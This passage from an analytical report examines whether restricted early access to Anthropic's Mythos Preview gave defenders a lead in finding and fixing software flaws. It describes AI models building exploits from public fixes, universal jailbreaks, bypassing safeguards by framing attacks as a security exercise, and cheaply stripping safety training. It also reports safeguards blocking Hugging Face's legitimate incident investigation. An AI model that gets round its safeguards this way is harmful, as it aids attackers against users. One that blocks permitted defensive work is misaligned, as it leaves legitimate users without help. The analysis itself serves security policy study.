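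The models also differed in building attacks. The full FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of data, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 bytes at a time. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. When AISLE explained the constraint to the smaller models, none suggested splitting the attack this way, although several proposed other methods that AISLE did not test.

Restricted models do not lead on every kind of flaw, either. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested a class of flaw that includes the online shop's missing check. Mythos, working inside Claude Security, ranked 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws found. An open-weight model found a larger share and raised proportionally fewer false alarms, for $4.29 a run. The ranking is rough because Semgrep judged Mythos's answers by a different method from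 the others and, as it noted, Claude Security looks for many kinds of flaw at once.

These tests suggest that early access gave defenders a modest advantage in spotting flaws and a larger one in searching whole projects unaided and building exploits. In April, an attacker who already knew where to look could have used a public model to spot flaws, but one who needed a finished exploit would have gained much more from Mythos Preview.

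### Are these the flaws that matter?

Glasswing's partners searched browsers, operating systems and encryption libraries, which are obvious targets. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls it sensible to give the makers of such software access first, but points out that language models work best on code like the code they were trained on. The software in industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks is less like that code. An attacker who specialises in one of those fields could supply the knowledge a model lacks, while the small manufacturer that wrote the software may have nobody who can do so to defend it.

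Many attackers also don't need a new flaw. Most of the operations Anthropic disrupted in 2026 used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, so finding every zero-day in Firefox would not have stopped them.

### Fixing the flaws in time

The third condition depends on the number of flaws, the time available and how fast maintainers can fix them. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 3,900 serious flaws, about the number Anthropic projected for its open-source scan, and defenders have six months before attackers get an equally capable model. Maintainers would have to fix 650 flaws a month to finish in time. At 50 a month, they would need six and a half years.

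| Fixes a month | Fixed after six months | Time to fix all 3,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 (8%) | 6.5 years |
| 100 | 600 (15%) | 3.25 years |
| 300 | 1,800 (46%) | 13 months |
| 650 | 3,900 (100%) | 6 months |

The 100-a-month row is closest to the actual rate, since Anthropic's dashboard recorded about 100 patches a month for flaws of all severities in September and October. The illustration leaves out newly found flaws. If scans added 40 a month while maintainers fixed 50, the backlog would shrink by 10 a month and take more than 32 years to clear.

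The order in which maintainers fix flaws can matter more than the total number of flaws. If attackers would only ever have used 5% of the 3,900 flaws, maintainers who could recognise those 195 would fix them all within four months, even at the slowest rate. Nobody can identify them reliably, but a working exploit is a good clue that attackers would use a flaw, which is one reason defenders need a model that can build exploits. The model's tendency to overrate severity makes it harder to fix flaws in the right order, because maintainers lose time on the wrong ones.

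Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release.

Even when developers fix a flaw promptly, the fix can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the finished update reaches users, an interval security specialists call the patch gap. Anyone who reads the change can work out what was wrong with the old version, which used to take considerable time and expertise.

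In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a downloadable open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build an attack, and it succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files from the user's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

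The test has limits. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, much of it on preparing a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. A real attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page.

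The best objection to the idea that fixes protect users in time is that every fix Glasswing produces for an open-source project also gives attackers a hint about the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the wait before they reach users. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to make use of such a hint.

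### How long the lead lasted

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but the first ones arrived much sooner.

| Model | When | Evidence of similar ability | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | An updated version beat Mythos 5 on some key benchmarks | Approved defenders only |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | On general sale with safeguards, after a limited preview |
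| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | August | Builds complete exploits by itself | Anyone can download it |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September | Scored 100% on ExploitBench; rated Critical | On general sale with safeguards |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | October, weights in November | Matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks | Anyone can download it |

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports the result for GPT-5.5-Cyber but does not name the benchmarks. Chinese models mattered more to defenders' head start than OpenAI's did, because an attacker could run GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission, while OpenAI kept control of who used its models and how.

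Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. Defenders in Glasswing had just under five months from the April announcement before a comparable model was free to download. Anthropic's forecast that "many" companies would catch up was then less than three months old. Anthropic acknowledged the change in September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". By November, however, only a few companies had caught up, not the "many" Anthropic had predicted.

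According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed them on ExploitBench. Z.ai reported those scores itself, and Fable 5's public safeguards may have lowered its result. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a broader index and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from August, that matches the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have had the same kind of skill as Mythos Preview without being quite as good.

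AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

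Large advances at the frontier can temporarily widen the gap between closed and open-weight models. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It took full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. On the 32-step practice network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. About four months later, anyone could download its successor, which matched a closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held.

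If the gap stays steady, defenders with access to the newest models will still have something better each time attackers gain an older capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, so a five-month gap amounts to roughly one doubling. That is a real advantage for an organisation that always has the newest model and can act on what it finds, but it doesn't protect systems whose flaws stay unfixed for a year.

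### When the gate is on only one model

Restrictions on hosted models have failed at times, as Anthropic's did in April, and users can sometimes get around a public model's safeguards with prompts. Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can respond by changing their safeguards, because every user reaches their models through the companies' servers.

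Z.ai gave up control over how people changed or used GLM-5.3 when it published the model's weights, as the company acknowledged. It had first run a staged release, in which selected security partners used the model in controlled environments while the company strengthened its protections. It trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. Fasano and colleagues got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals from Z.ai or any other host of the model when they described their attacks on Firefox as a security exercise.

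Access tiers cannot restrict who uses a model once its weights are public, and people can cheaply remove the refusals trained into it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Identity checks on Mythos users do not stop criminals who never apply for access.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concluded that it was too late to restrict such abilities. The article responded to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The article is right that a single company's restriction cannot keep an ability scarce for long. But "moot" goes too far, because Kimi K3 failed to complete a single ExploitBench attack in July, which shows that the best restricted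 models still had abilities the open ones lacked. The restriction gave defenders months to prepare, and its value depended on how they used that time.

### Who pays for the restriction

Restrictions can hurt defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models during the summer, safeguards on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. The requests presumably looked like hacking because they concerned a hacking incident. An approved account might have prevented the problem, but few victims know in advance that they will need one.

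Small organisations had the least chance of getting into Glasswing. Schools, clinics and water utilities are frequent targets and often lack the staff to use a powerful model even if offered one. Their suppliers' fixes do not help them if they run unusual software or install updates late. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai used this argument against Anthropic's approach, saying that advanced defensive tools should go to open-source developers and smaller security teams instead of staying with a few closed-model companies. Z.ai was promoting its own product, which attackers can also download.

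Differential access could help small organisations without giving each of them the model. A government or developer could keep a very capable system to itself and use it to run practice attacks for other organisations. A water company, for example, would receive a list of its weaknesses without having access to the model, but it would still need somebody to fix them.

Access outside the United States depended first on an American company's decision and then on the American government's. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries but left out most of the world, and ten days later the export order cut off foreign users altogether. Foreign governments therefore have a reason to prefer Chinese models they can run on their own computers, even ones with weak safeguards. If enough of them do, restrictions meant to limit dangerous models could increase demand for models that nobody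 can restrict.

The restriction also slowed independent research. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security all compared public models with Anthropic's published account of Mythos Preview instead of testing the model itself under the same conditions, so a basic dispute about what it added went on for months. The chosen companies also gained commercially. Early access let CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, learn what the model could do while smaller competitors waited. Nobody has measured how many sales they gained, and any selection of capable defenders would probably have included them.

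### Attacks in 2026

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had entered the public record by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share of a much larger total means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, attackers would have used about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total, leaving defenders with about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with. The true figure may be higher, because attackers do not announce their successes and may yet use flaws that became public only recently. It is also possible that attackers were using some of the 1,400 all along and AI only helped defenders notice.

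Flaws that Anthropic found appear to have been exploited less often than average. VulnCheck had traced 442 flaws to the company and knew that attackers had used two of them, or about 0.5%. The share could be low because the flaws were fixed early or because attackers had no use for them.

There were also signs of more ambitious attacks. In August the security firm Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In October there was a rush of disclosures of critical flaws, including some in the software-development platform GitLab. Some people called the month "Black October", and the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. However, many of these disclosures came from defenders looking harder for flaws, and a disclosure does not mean that an attack took place.

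In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) checked the warnings about Mythos Preview against what happened in the months after GLM-5.3's release. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that little had changed since the weights came out. He had also argued that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine", with attacks growing faster but not jumping suddenly. After the October disclosures, he largely stood by this view but was more nervous, and was no longer sure that "fine" described an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software.

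The absence of a catastrophe after August is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what would have happened after an open release in April. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, the makers of major browsers, operating systems and cloud services had spent almost five months searching their code with a similar or stronger model, and Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. In April, attackers would have had the same tool while many of those flaws were still unfixed.
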